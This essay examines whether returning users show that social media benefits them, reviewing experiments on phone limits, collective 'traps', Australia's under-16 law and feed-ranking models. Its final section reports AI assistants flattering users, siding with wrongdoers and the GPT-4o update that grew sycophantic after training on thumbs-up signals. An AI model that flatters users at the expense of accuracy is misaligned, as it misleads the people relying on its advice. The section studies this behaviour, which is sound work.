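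The researchers say the reduction in depression symptoms, an effect size of 0.56, compares favorably with that of antidepressants. This figure is not comparable with the 0.06 SD from the 2020 Facebook study because it is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, not by the usual spread between people, which often gives a larger number. In an article on the trial, Ferdinand points out that participants knew it was about smartphone use, so their expectations could have raised the figure, as in the deactivation experiments.

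The McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57 percent of participants installed the app that blocked mobile internet, and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block on for at least ten days had started with better mental health and attention than the rest. People who complied only partly also improved, though by less, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025).

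People who dropped out may have been right about what suited them. A phone without internet has no maps, banking or work email, and someone might reasonably decide that feeling better is not worth losing these. But if people reject the block because they expect it to make them miserable, the results suggest that many of them are wrong.

### Limits that work and limits that don't

Time limits have a mixed record outside the 2020 experiment. *Does Setting a Time Limit Affect Time Spent?*, a 2023 preprint by Silverman, Srna and Etkin, covers ten experiments in which people mostly set reminders for themselves. According to Nesi's summary in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, in most cases people with a limit spent at least as much time on the fun activity as people without one, apparently because they treated the limit as time they were free to use. Only very low limits reduced use. In one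 experiment, 51 percent of people believed their limit was helping, and only 8 percent realized it was making them spend more time.

Phone Dashboard closed the app, whereas people can ignore a reminder. The researchers also encouraged people to set limits at the level they considered ideal, and many wanted to use their phones less. Someone who uses TikTok for 40 minutes a day and sets a one-hour limit is allowing herself to use it more.

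A limit also seems to need the user's consent. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies in which researchers set limits for young adults. In the first three, most of those with a limit had to stay under 30 minutes a day, down from nearly three hours. Only 10 percent managed it for even one week, and well-being did not improve in the groups given that limit. Because so few people complied, the studies provide almost no evidence about the effects of cutting down, but they show that young adults who haven't asked for a limit mostly ignore it.

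Smaller obstacles can also reduce use considerably. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 teenagers installed an app that interrupted them when they opened social media. One group had to say how long they meant to stay, and got a reminder if they went over. Their use fell by 31 percent over four weeks. Another group had to wait six seconds, and their use fell by 36 percent. They opened the apps 59 percent less often, but stayed longer each time. Many of the visits they skipped were evidently not worth a six-second wait to them, which casts doubt on the premise that people return to what they want.

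The teenagers were as satisfied with social media as before but reported no better well-being, so the time they gave up may have done them little good or harm. The study compared each group with its own first two weeks and had no group without an intervention, so some of the fall in use could have happened anyway. Every fifth time members of a third group opened social media, the app asked them why. Their use hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the season or the novelty of taking part explains most of the fall.

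Allcott and colleagues suggest in their 2026 brief that a short wait might be enough if temptation fades quickly. Someone deciding whether to open an app two minutes from now would then choose almost as she would have in advance. They are studying this with the different delays in their experiment.

### If people minded, wouldn't they set a limit?

Phones already have free tools for limiting use, but only 5 percent of participants in the 2020 experiment reported using an app to limit their phone use at the start. Yet 23 percent were moderately or very interested in limits, and more than half thought they used their phones too much. A skeptic could say that people like to complain about their phones, but would take the few minutes needed to set a limit if the problem really bothered them.

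This explanation fits the size of the loss. If overuse costs a person about $1.50 a week by her own estimate, she has little reason to look for a remedy. Allcott and colleagues list this explanation among the possible reasons so few people use the tools.

But the same people used limits eagerly once someone gave them a good tool, and most kept them for weeks. The tools people already have are worse. Apple's Screen Time lets users easily ignore their own limits, as *SwitchTube* (2026) points out, and stricter tools generally reduce use more. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) describes how Instagram, YouTube and TikTok give their time controls different names and put the detailed settings behind several menus. A user who ignores a tool like this may have correctly judged that it would not help her.

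Other people don't set limits because they don't expect to need them. Laibson (2018) notes that people who are unaware of their self-control problems would never restrict their own choices unless they got something in return. The people who would benefit most from a limit may therefore see little reason to set one. In the 2020 experiment, the average participant underestimated temptation by only a quarter, so unawareness explains some of the low demand for limits but probably not most of it.

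Setting a limit is also an imperfect sign of a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts committing them to go to the gym, and found that some accepted because of mistaken beliefs or because they were unsure what the contract was worth to them. Allcott and colleagues think this matters less in their experiment, where people kept their limits for weeks and those who used limits most also reported the most trouble with their phones.

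The skeptic is probably right about the many people who overuse their phones by a few minutes a day. The argument is much weaker for the 13 percent whose self-control problems add more than 100 minutes to their use. The skeptic also assumes that people who want a limit will get around to setting one, but someone who keeps scrolling past the time she meant to stop may put that off for the same reason.

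## Using a platform one wishes did not exist

A student may use Instagram no more than she planned to, know exactly what a month without it would be like, and still wish nobody had invented it. She keeps her account because her friends make plans there. The inference from retention fails in her case because premise 4, that a user's choice does not depend on everyone else's, is false.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether TikTok and Instagram are what they call product market traps. These are products that people feel pressure to use because others do, although they would prefer that the products did not exist.

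### How an app can spread while most of its users lose

Suppose a woman has nine friends and a new app appears. Using it costs her $20 a month in wasted evenings, minus $1 for each friend she can reach there. Staying off costs her $3 for each friend who uses it, because she misses out on their jokes and plans. These numbers are invented. The table compares each outcome with a world without the app.

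| Friends on the app | If she joins | If she stays off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$20 | $0 | stay off, by $20 |
| 3 | −$17 | −$9 | stay off, by $8 |
| 6 | −$14 | −$18 | join, by $4 |
| 9 | −$11 | −$27 | join, by $16 |

Three of her friends like the app and join at once. The others dislike it to different degrees, and each person who joins makes staying off it worse for the rest. A friend for whom the app wastes only $10 a month joins once those three have, and ends up $1 worse off than if the app had never existed. The woman joins after six of her friends have. When all ten people are on the app, the three who like it are better off and the other seven may all be worse off, even though each person chose sensibly.

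She now opens the app every day and would ask for $16 to leave it. An economist who used that price to estimate consumer surplus would record a gain of $16, but she has lost $11. The $16 measures the difference to her between being on the app and being off it while her friends stay. Whether she benefits from the app's existence depends on how her present situation compares with a month in which nobody has it.

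This differs from an ordinary network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to its users as more people join. Uber works better for riders when it has more drivers, but someone who never uses it loses little when her neighbors do. If the same were true of the app, every entry under "If she stays off" would be zero, and she would join only if joining made her better off than if the app did not exist.

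An app can have both effects at once, like the $1 and the $3 in the example. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the experiment by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why other people's use might hurt someone who stays away. For instance, her friends may criticize her for being different, or she may worry about missing social news. People who join early mostly benefit, since they join while there is still little to miss. Trapped users make up a larger share of users as the platform grows.

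A company can therefore raise demand by making things worse for people who don't use its product. TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators look closely at such features. These features could raise retention, as could a real improvement, and the retention figure would not show which was responsible.

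### Three prices for the same four weeks

In the experiment, researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, a maps app, which has no social side. The table gives the average answers of each platform's current users for a four-week break.

| Who quits | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | she asks for $55 | she asks for $47 |
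| The student, while the researchers ask the other participants at her university to quit too | she asks for $39 | she asks for $37 |
| All participants at her university, including her | she would pay $24 | she would pay $6 |

About 90 percent of users in the sample wanted to be paid to quit while others stayed on, so by the standard measure nearly all of them benefit from the platforms. But 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. These users seem to be trapped into using a platform they would rather nobody on campus had.

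Being off TikTok for four weeks while everyone else is on it would cost the average user an estimated $79 ($55 + $24), compared with nobody having the platform. The same calculation gives $53 for Instagram and $27 ($16 + $11) for the invented example, where nine friends are on the app. The real figures are rough because they add asking prices to what people would pay, and asking prices tend to be higher.

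The $39 and $37 are harder to interpret. Bursztyn and colleagues use them to isolate ordinary network effects, reasoning that a platform is less useful with fewer people on it. But by their own account of the trap, a student who stays off the platform also misses less when others leave. If three of the woman's nine friends left the app, her price would fall from $16 to $4. Only $3 of that $12 drop would come from having fewer friends to reach on the app, and the other $9 would come from missing less by staying off it.

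Students who did not use the platforms wanted them shut down even more than users did. About 83 percent of TikTok non-users and 56 percent of Instagram non-users would pay for a four-week shutdown on campus. Including non-users raises the average amount students would pay from $24 to $43 for TikTok and from $6 to $9 for Instagram.

These payments are good evidence that non-users dislike the platforms being on campus, but they don't show why. A student might pay because her friends scroll through dinner or make plans without her, in which case their use harms her. She might also pay because she disapproves of TikTok and thinks her classmates would be better off without it. It is doubtful whether that opinion about their lives should count as a loss to her.

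### Real stakes for a whole campus

For the case where a student quits alone, the researchers used a random offer, as in the BDM method. A collective decision is harder to enforce because researchers cannot take TikTok away from people who have not agreed to give it up.

One solution is to limit the decision to people in the study and tell them that one randomly drawn answer may determine the outcome for all of them. A student who falsely claims that she would pay $24 for a shutdown then risks losing the money, and one who conceals how much she likes TikTok risks losing access to it for a month. The chance of being drawn can be tiny, as it was in the 2018 Facebook experiment.

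Bursztyn and colleagues told students that their choices had meaningful financial stakes, and asked about a shutdown among participating students, which researchers could in principle carry out. They also report that almost all participants understood the design. But a student could understand the design and still doubt that anyone would organize a shutdown across her university, and she would then have no more financial incentive to answer truthfully than in an ordinary survey.

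Even if a student believes the scenario, part of what she is valuing remains hypothetical. Students outside the study would keep their accounts, as would her friends from school and the strangers who make most of the videos she watches. The answers therefore measure the value of removing a platform from the people around her, which is a much more limited change than removing it everywhere.

### Talk against money

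The researchers also asked the students directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without each product. No payment depended on their answers.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% | 5% |
| Users who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% | 5% |

These answers may not reflect what students really want, because complaining about social media is respectable and has no consequences for them. The figure for the maps app shows at least that students don't wish away everything on their phones. But it is a lenient test, because nobody feels embarrassed about using a map. A better comparison would be a product with a poor reputation that people use alone, such as a mindless phone game. If many players also wished that the game did not exist, the wish would have little to do with other people.

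The prices are better evidence against the skeptic. If students were only talking, more of them would wish a platform away than would pay to be rid of it. Instagram fits that pattern to some extent, since 57 percent of users would prefer a world without it and 46 percent put a negative value on having it on campus. For TikTok the pattern is reversed, with 33 percent and 60 percent. Bursztyn and colleagues also find that students who gave the anti-platform answer to one question tended to give it to the other.

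However, the TikTok figures concern a four-week break that everyone takes together, not abolition. A student might gladly pay for nobody on campus to have TikTok in the month before exams, but want it back afterwards. Many of the 60 percent may be in this position, and they don't quite fit the definition of a trap, which requires users to prefer that the product did not exist.

Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. This was the main reason for 76 percent of them on Instagram but only 40 percent on TikTok, where others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. A desire for protection from their own overuse may partly explain why students want a shutdown, but it cannot be the full explanation. A student who only wanted to escape temptation could quit alone, and she would have had no reason to demand $55 from the researchers for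 doing so. Her willingness to pay for a shutdown while demanding payment to quit alone must have something to do with the other students.

It is less clear how far the results apply beyond students. Students on a campus are unusually closely connected, since they are about the same age, meet every day and hear about the same parties. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that older adults may fear missing out less and use social media more for information. A retired man who reads a gardening group on Facebook, for example, probably isn't there because his neighbors are. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the idea, having founded a company, Nomo, that arranges for groups to take time off social media together. For now, the experiment provides strong evidence that traps can exist, but only weak evidence of how common they are among adults.

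### Quitting alone and quitting together

The trap explains why a person who wishes an app did not exist can be right to keep using it. In the example, the woman would go from −$11 to −$27 if she left by herself.

This seems to conflict with the deactivation experiments, in which people who quit Facebook while their friends stayed felt slightly better on average. The difference may partly be that those studies measured mood, while a student's price for leaving also reflects things like hearing about a party. The platforms and the people were different too. The fear of missing out is also a prediction that can be wrong. People who quit in 2018 lowered their price after a month away, so some of them had probably exaggerated what they would miss. A student whose fear is exaggerated can escape by trying a month off alone, but if her fear is accurate, she needs her friends to leave as well. Her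 price for a campus-wide shutdown is also a prediction, and few students can have experienced one.

Almost none of the deactivation experiments could have detected a trap, however many people took part. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why by distinguishing the effect of a local intervention, in which one person quits, from that of a global one, in which everybody does. In simplified form, let *Y* be a person's well-being, which depends on what she does and on what others do:

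local effect = *Y*(she quits, others stay) − *Y*(she stays, others stay)

global effect = *Y*(she quits, others quit) − *Y*(she stays, others stay)

For the woman in the example, the local effect is −27 − (−11) = −16 and the global effect is 0 − (−11) = +11. An experiment that paid her to quit would correctly show that leaving made her worse off, but it would not show whether she would be better off if nobody in her circle used the app. Recruiting thousands more people like her from different towns would only make the estimate of −16 more precise.

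Felton compares this with a badly ventilated apartment building full of smokers. If one smoker quits, he still breathes everyone else's smoke, so his lungs improve less than if the whole building quit. Felton adds that the comparison is about the logic and doesn't imply that social media is as harmful as smoking. Someone who leaves social media may likewise still see posts on her friends' phones or become anxious because they are. Her friends may rarely meet in person any more. News outlets may publish gloomier stories because those spread better online, and she will read them whether or not she has an account.

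Felton uses the distinction to defend the hypothesis that the mass adoption of social media has harmed American teenagers. Critics object that trials find only small effects. Felton replies that the trials test the effect of quitting for a few weeks after years of use, whereas the hypothesis is about growing up with social media among peers who use it too. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks.

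This is a good reply to the critics, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. Other people's use can also have the opposite effect. Someone who quits Facebook alone can still hear the news from friends who read it there, so the experiments may understate how much less informed people would be if everybody left. Felton therefore recommends trials that assign entire schools at random, but expects even these to be imperfect, since students have friends at other schools and many would probably ignore a request to quit.

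### Australia's age limit

Australia has come closer than any experiment to removing a whole network. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is evaluating the law with academics from Stanford University and published the first results in *Early days, early insights* (2026). The researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around when the law took effect, and again about three months later.

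| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Believed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Believed that children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Most of the network is still on the platforms. Half of the children who had kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children used social media about as often as before the policy, and their well-being, sleep and self-esteem did not change. The eSafety Commissioner concludes that it is too early to judge whether the policy can achieve its aims, because platforms have not yet properly implemented it.

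*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study in the *BMJ*, has similar findings. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The law does not cover the oldest group, so it serves as a rough comparison. If use among younger adolescents would otherwise have risen too, the law may have had a larger effect than the before-and-after figures suggest. But the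 groups are small, and the habits of 16-year-olds may not be a good guide to those of 13-year-olds.

The most interesting result for premise 4 is that fewer children now believe that those without social media are missing out. Their beliefs about what other children do also changed more than actual use did. Fear of missing out depends on what people think their friends are doing, so a trap might start to weaken before many people have left. One child told the regulator that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has." Another, who complied while friends stayed, was in the position of someone who quits alone: "just because I follow the rules I miss out."

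The change in beliefs may have other causes. The regulator's survey has no comparison group, and there was a lot of publicity about the harms of social media in the months around the start of the law. The share of parents who said they felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent, but parents' worry that their own child would be left out did not change.

Public support for the law is also weak evidence of a trap, because the law restricts children and adults would keep their own accounts. In a spring 2026 survey, 79 percent of Australian adults who use social media every day supported restricting children's access, according to Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026).

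Australia has since doubled the maximum fine for platforms that don't comply. The regulator scheduled further surveys for the middle and end of 2026 and for late 2027. These surveys can test premise 4 only if platforms remove most of the remaining accounts, because a child who loses her account while her friends keep theirs is in much the same position as a participant in a deactivation experiment.

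## When returning users are evidence of value

Habit, temptation and social pressure can each keep people on a platform that does them little good. Someone who defends retention can accept this and still argue that it is much better evidence of value than clicks or minutes. A click takes half a second, and a user may regret it almost immediately. A user who comes back a month later has had time to forget any particular post, remembers how her earlier visits went, and has had plenty of chances to do something else. Exaggerated headlines can get her to click a few times, but if most of her visits disappoint her, she will stop visiting. Retention should therefore filter out much of what people regret. It also doesn't require anyone to trust survey answers or to decide for users which pleasures are worthwhile.

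*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models this idea mathematically. A user visits more often when the value she gets from the platform's recommendations exceeds a fixed rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. If the recommendations stay poor, her visits become rarer until she leaves. In this model, a platform can't keep people for long without giving them something they value. But the model assumes that visits follow value, so we can't use it to learn when that assumption holds.

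### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) asks how a platform could fail its users even if its only goal were to make them happy. It compares the platform to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may be hoping he will take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and her welfare is whatever the reflective self gets. She looks at posts one at a time. Three numbers describe her feed:

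- *v* is the average value of a post to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the feed's pull, the probability that a post hooks her impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to.

She could also spend the time on something else, which would be worth *W* per post. While she is interested, she gains *v* − *W* from each post, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Then she has had enough, but she keeps scrolling for as long as each post hooks her. That adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So for each visit,

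expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose two feeds show her the same videos, but one plays the next video automatically, which increases its pull. For both feeds, let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9.

| | Plain feed | Autoplay feed |
|---|---|---|
| Pull (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Videos while she is interested | 10 | 10 |
| Videos after she has had enough | 1 | 9 |
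| Length of the visit | 11 | 19 |
| Welfare from the visit | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

A platform that judged the feeds by how long she stayed would choose autoplay, which gives her a ninth of the benefit of the plain feed. But longer visits can also be a good sign. If the videos were good enough to hold her interest for 18 instead of 10, she would also watch 19 on the plain feed, and her welfare would be 17. The platform can't tell from the count of 19 alone whether her welfare was 17 or 1.

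Visits can also get longer without any temptation. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need ten minutes with a rambling series of clips but only two with one good video. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, the feed with the longest visits can be worse for the user than another feed only if it has more pull or holds her interest for longer with less valuable posts. Visit length is a good guide to how well a feed serves the user when no post has much pull and all posts are about equally valuable.

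### Who decides to open the app

In the model, the reflective self alone decides whether to open the app, and the impulsive self takes over only once the user is on the platform. The reflective self knows how much she will gain from a visit on average, after accounting for the time she will waste, and stays away if she expects a net loss. These are strong assumptions, and they amount to premises 2 and 3 of the inference from retention. If they hold, a return visit shows that the user expects to benefit.

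However, returning shows only that the benefit is greater than zero. The woman in the example returns to both feeds, although one is worth nine times as much to her. If the platform keeps increasing the pull of the autoplay feed, her visits get longer until *p* reaches about 0.91. At that point she watches 20 videos per visit and gains nothing from them. With any more pull, she quits. The platform would see her visits get longer and longer, then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only the pull, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with a benefit of zero.

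Retention is more informative across many users, because they differ in what else they could do with their time. Suppose that *W*, the value of a user's time per video, is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2. The plain feed would attract the 88 percent of users whose time is worth less than about 1.82 per video, while the autoplay feed would attract only the 37 percent whose time is worth less than about 1.05. Ranking the feeds by the share of users who visit therefore gives the correct order, unlike ranking them by visit length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at both measures, since longer visits by fewer people are a sign that a feed is too hard to stop watching. A platform could also suggest breaks and see who leaves, since people who are still interested will mostly carry on, while those who are only hooked will have a chance to stop.

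Real users don't always reflect before opening an app. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that people come across a platform's content when friends share it elsewhere, which gives them no chance to reflect and decline. Notifications have a similar effect. If a six-second wait is enough to prevent many visits, as it was in the Danish study of teenagers, those visits can't involve much reflection.

Returning users are therefore more plausible evidence of value when retention is measured over months than over an afternoon. But a monthly figure is cruder, because it doesn't measure how many of a user's visits were impulsive.

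### Inferring value from the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and their Meta colleagues accept that impulse can bring people back as well as keep them scrolling. They propose using the timing of people's returns to distinguish impulse from value.

They use a type of model that also describes earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. A visit to the platform makes further visits more likely in two ways. Gripping content creates an urge to return that soon fades, and valuable content gives the user a reason to return that lasts longer. At any moment, the rate at which she visits is a base rate plus, for each past visit,

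*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*t*)

where *t* is the time since that visit. The first term is impulse and the second is value. The *a*'s are the average numbers of extra visits that each one directly causes, and the *b*'s are the speeds at which they fade. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set *b*₁ to 4 and *b*₂ to 1. If we measure time in days and let each *a* be 0.4, a single visit has the following effects.

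| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day from impulse | Extra visits per day from value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Half a day | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| One day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Two days | less than 0.01 | 0.05 |

Right after the visit, impulse is four times as strong as value, and a day later value is five times as strong as impulse. If people who watch gossip videos tend to come back within hours, and people who watch science videos tend to come back days later, the model attributes the quick returns to impulse and the later ones to value. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform with enough data could estimate both effects from what people view and when they return. It could then recommend the content with the most value. In their simulations, this gave users as much value as the available content allowed, while ranking by engagement gave them far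 less when impulse and value conflicted even slightly.

A count of returning users can't show whether impulse or value brought them back. In the example, each produces 0.4 extra visits in total, and only the timing differs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn that a platform could increase its daily active users by making each session gripping enough to bring people back on impulse.

The method depends on impulse fading faster than value. When the researchers made both fade at the same speed, their estimates of what users valued became very inaccurate. They tested the method only on data they generated from their own model, so the results show that it works if people behave as the model assumes. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone keeps coming back regardless of how her visits go.

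In the 2020 experiment on phone apps, habits lasted for weeks, far longer than the gap between two visits, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. A method that treats every slow-fading influence as value would count habit as value too. Agarwal and colleagues concede that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. But they cite earlier studies in which value and long-term retention went together, and they expect return visits to be a better guide to value on average than clicks or watch time. That seems reasonable, though return visits could still be a poor measure of welfare.

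### Hiding toxic posts

If people learn to avoid what they regret, a platform with fewer hostile posts should keep its users at least as well as one with more. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that hid such posts. According to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that tracked their activity. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid rude, disrespectful or hostile text for six weeks. In an early draft of the paper, 6.6 percent of the content that users saw was classified as toxic.

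People who no longer saw toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so a company that removed it would lose money. They also posted less toxic content, so hiding it benefits other users too. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, and concluded that more engagement doesn't necessarily mean greater welfare. Someone may open a thread to find out why strangers are insulting each other and gain nothing from knowing. Still, some people enjoy a quarrel, and curiosity alone doesn't prove that opening the thread was a mistake.

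Use may also have dropped because hiding posts left people with less to read, or because the extension slowed pages down by checking every post. The researchers have since registered an experiment on such delays, *Perception of browser extension* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). A pilot suggested that delays make no difference to users, and the researchers plan to adjust their results if the full experiment shows otherwise.

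A defender of retention could also object that six weeks is too short. Without hostile posts, people immediately lose a reason to keep reading, but they may take months to notice that the platform has become more pleasant and start visiting more often. Meta has described a similar case.

### A year with fewer notifications

*Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. At first these users used Facebook less, as one would expect if notifications bring in people who would not otherwise have come. Meta's analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. The users' activity gradually recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications.

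The best evidence for treating retention as a sign of value comes from an experiment on notifications. Frequent notifications brought people in but also annoyed them, and the annoyance took much longer to affect their behavior. Anyone who had stopped the experiment early would have concluded that more notifications were better. Retention can therefore be a sign of value over a year but not over the first few weeks, which is a problem for companies that want quick results.

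Meta (2022) reports that Instagram also sent fewer notifications without losing engagement. Its earlier system chose notifications that people were likely to click. A new system chose those most likely to change what people did, which substantially reduced the number sent. Evidently, many of the notifications people had been clicking had little effect on how much they used Instagram.

Both accounts come from Meta, which has an obvious interest in publicizing cases where helping users also helps the company. The notification experiment also shows that use increased, not that welfare did. People who received fewer notifications may have liked Facebook better. They may also have been less likely than the others to turn notifications off altogether, in which case Facebook could still reach more of them at the end of the year.

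### What Twitter users wanted to see

The toxicity and notification experiments measured what people did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, also asked people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

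| | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Participant wanted to see such tweets | up 0.06 SD |
| Participant wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | down 0.18 SD |
| Author expressed anger | up 0.47 SD |
| Author of a political tweet expressed hostility to the other side | up 0.24 SD |
| Participant felt angry | up 0.27 SD |
| Participant felt happy | up 0.12 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But people only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to those they would have seen without ranking, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones. If time were a good measure of what people want, they should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets.

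The ranked tweets made people happier, but also angrier, more anxious and sadder. Milli and colleagues had expected them to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test which ranking algorithms keep users coming back, and the researchers assumed that people return to what makes them feel good. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed, and the failure counts against the idea that retention filters out whatever is unpleasant. It doesn't refute the idea, because Twitter ranked tweets by predicted likes, replies and similar reactions, and might have chosen different ones if it had optimized for retention alone.

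People's answers about individual tweets are also an imperfect measure of considered welfare. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by how much people said they wanted them, the resulting feed was less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. On reflection, a reader might want to hear more from her opponents. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one moment in each person's feed.

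Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied people's broader values instead of their opinions of single tweets. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they compared the values expressed in the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 715 Americans with the values those users said they held. They found a mismatch, which they trace to tensions in what people engage with. This suggests that a feed can follow people's behavior closely and still conflict with what they say matters to them.

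### Four conditions

For some products, retention is good evidence of considered welfare. People open a maps app when they need to get somewhere, and they soon find out whether it took them to the right place. If it didn't, they can switch to another app without affecting their friends. They have little reason to come back unless the app helps them. Social media differs to some extent in all of these ways.

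Returning users are better evidence of value when habit is weak. When habit is strong, people may return because they returned before. The experiment on phone apps showed that social media does not meet this condition. Returning is even weaker evidence for people with self-control problems. A habit can form around something worthwhile, but retention then shows less about whether it is still worthwhile.

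**Users can perceive quality.** People can stop using a bad product only if they notice that it is bad. Social media only partly meets this condition. Users can tell whether a video is funny, but they are unlikely to notice a slight change in their mood or to know which of the stories they believed were false. In the 2018 experiment, even experienced users valued Facebook less after a month away. This condition also matters for chatbots, which companies test for retention too.

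**Leaving is easy.** If it isn't, people may stay with a product they would not choose again. Social media comes closest to meeting this condition. Deactivating a Facebook account is free and easy to reverse, but moving to a competitor is harder because people can't take their groups and contacts with them.

One condition is that users face no social pressure to return. TikTok and Instagram don't meet this condition for many of the college students Bursztyn and colleagues studied. It is less clear whether Facebook meets it for older adults.

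A company can partly account for habit, the difficulty of leaving and the influence of friends by comparing two versions of the same platform, because these factors start out similar in both groups of users. If more people in one group are still there after a year, they most likely prefer their version. This works only if the change being tested doesn't affect those factors itself. Hiding comments from people without an account, for example, makes it harder to leave.

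## Flattering AI assistants and the users who return to them

People who ask a chatbot for advice can easily tell whether the answer was pleasant, but often not whether it was right. When users can't judge how good the advice is, the fact that they return is weak evidence that it helps them, and flattery makes the advice harder to judge. An assistant that flatters people might therefore bring more of them back while giving them worse advice.

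Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The Decoder quotes a mild example in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked whether that was okay. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was "unfortunate that the park did not provide trash bins".

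*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) distinguishes agreeing with a false statement from affirming the user as a person. A chatbot can affirm a user while contradicting her. In the paper's example, she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you", which she can't check by looking it up.

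Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The community sided with none of these writers because the researchers had chosen the posts for that verdict, but the result held up when they used other people's judgments. When the models took a clear position on dubious actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the action 47 percent of the time. These figures describe models from mid-2025 and may not hold for current ones.

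### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

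OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, the company scores them on a weighted mix of signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

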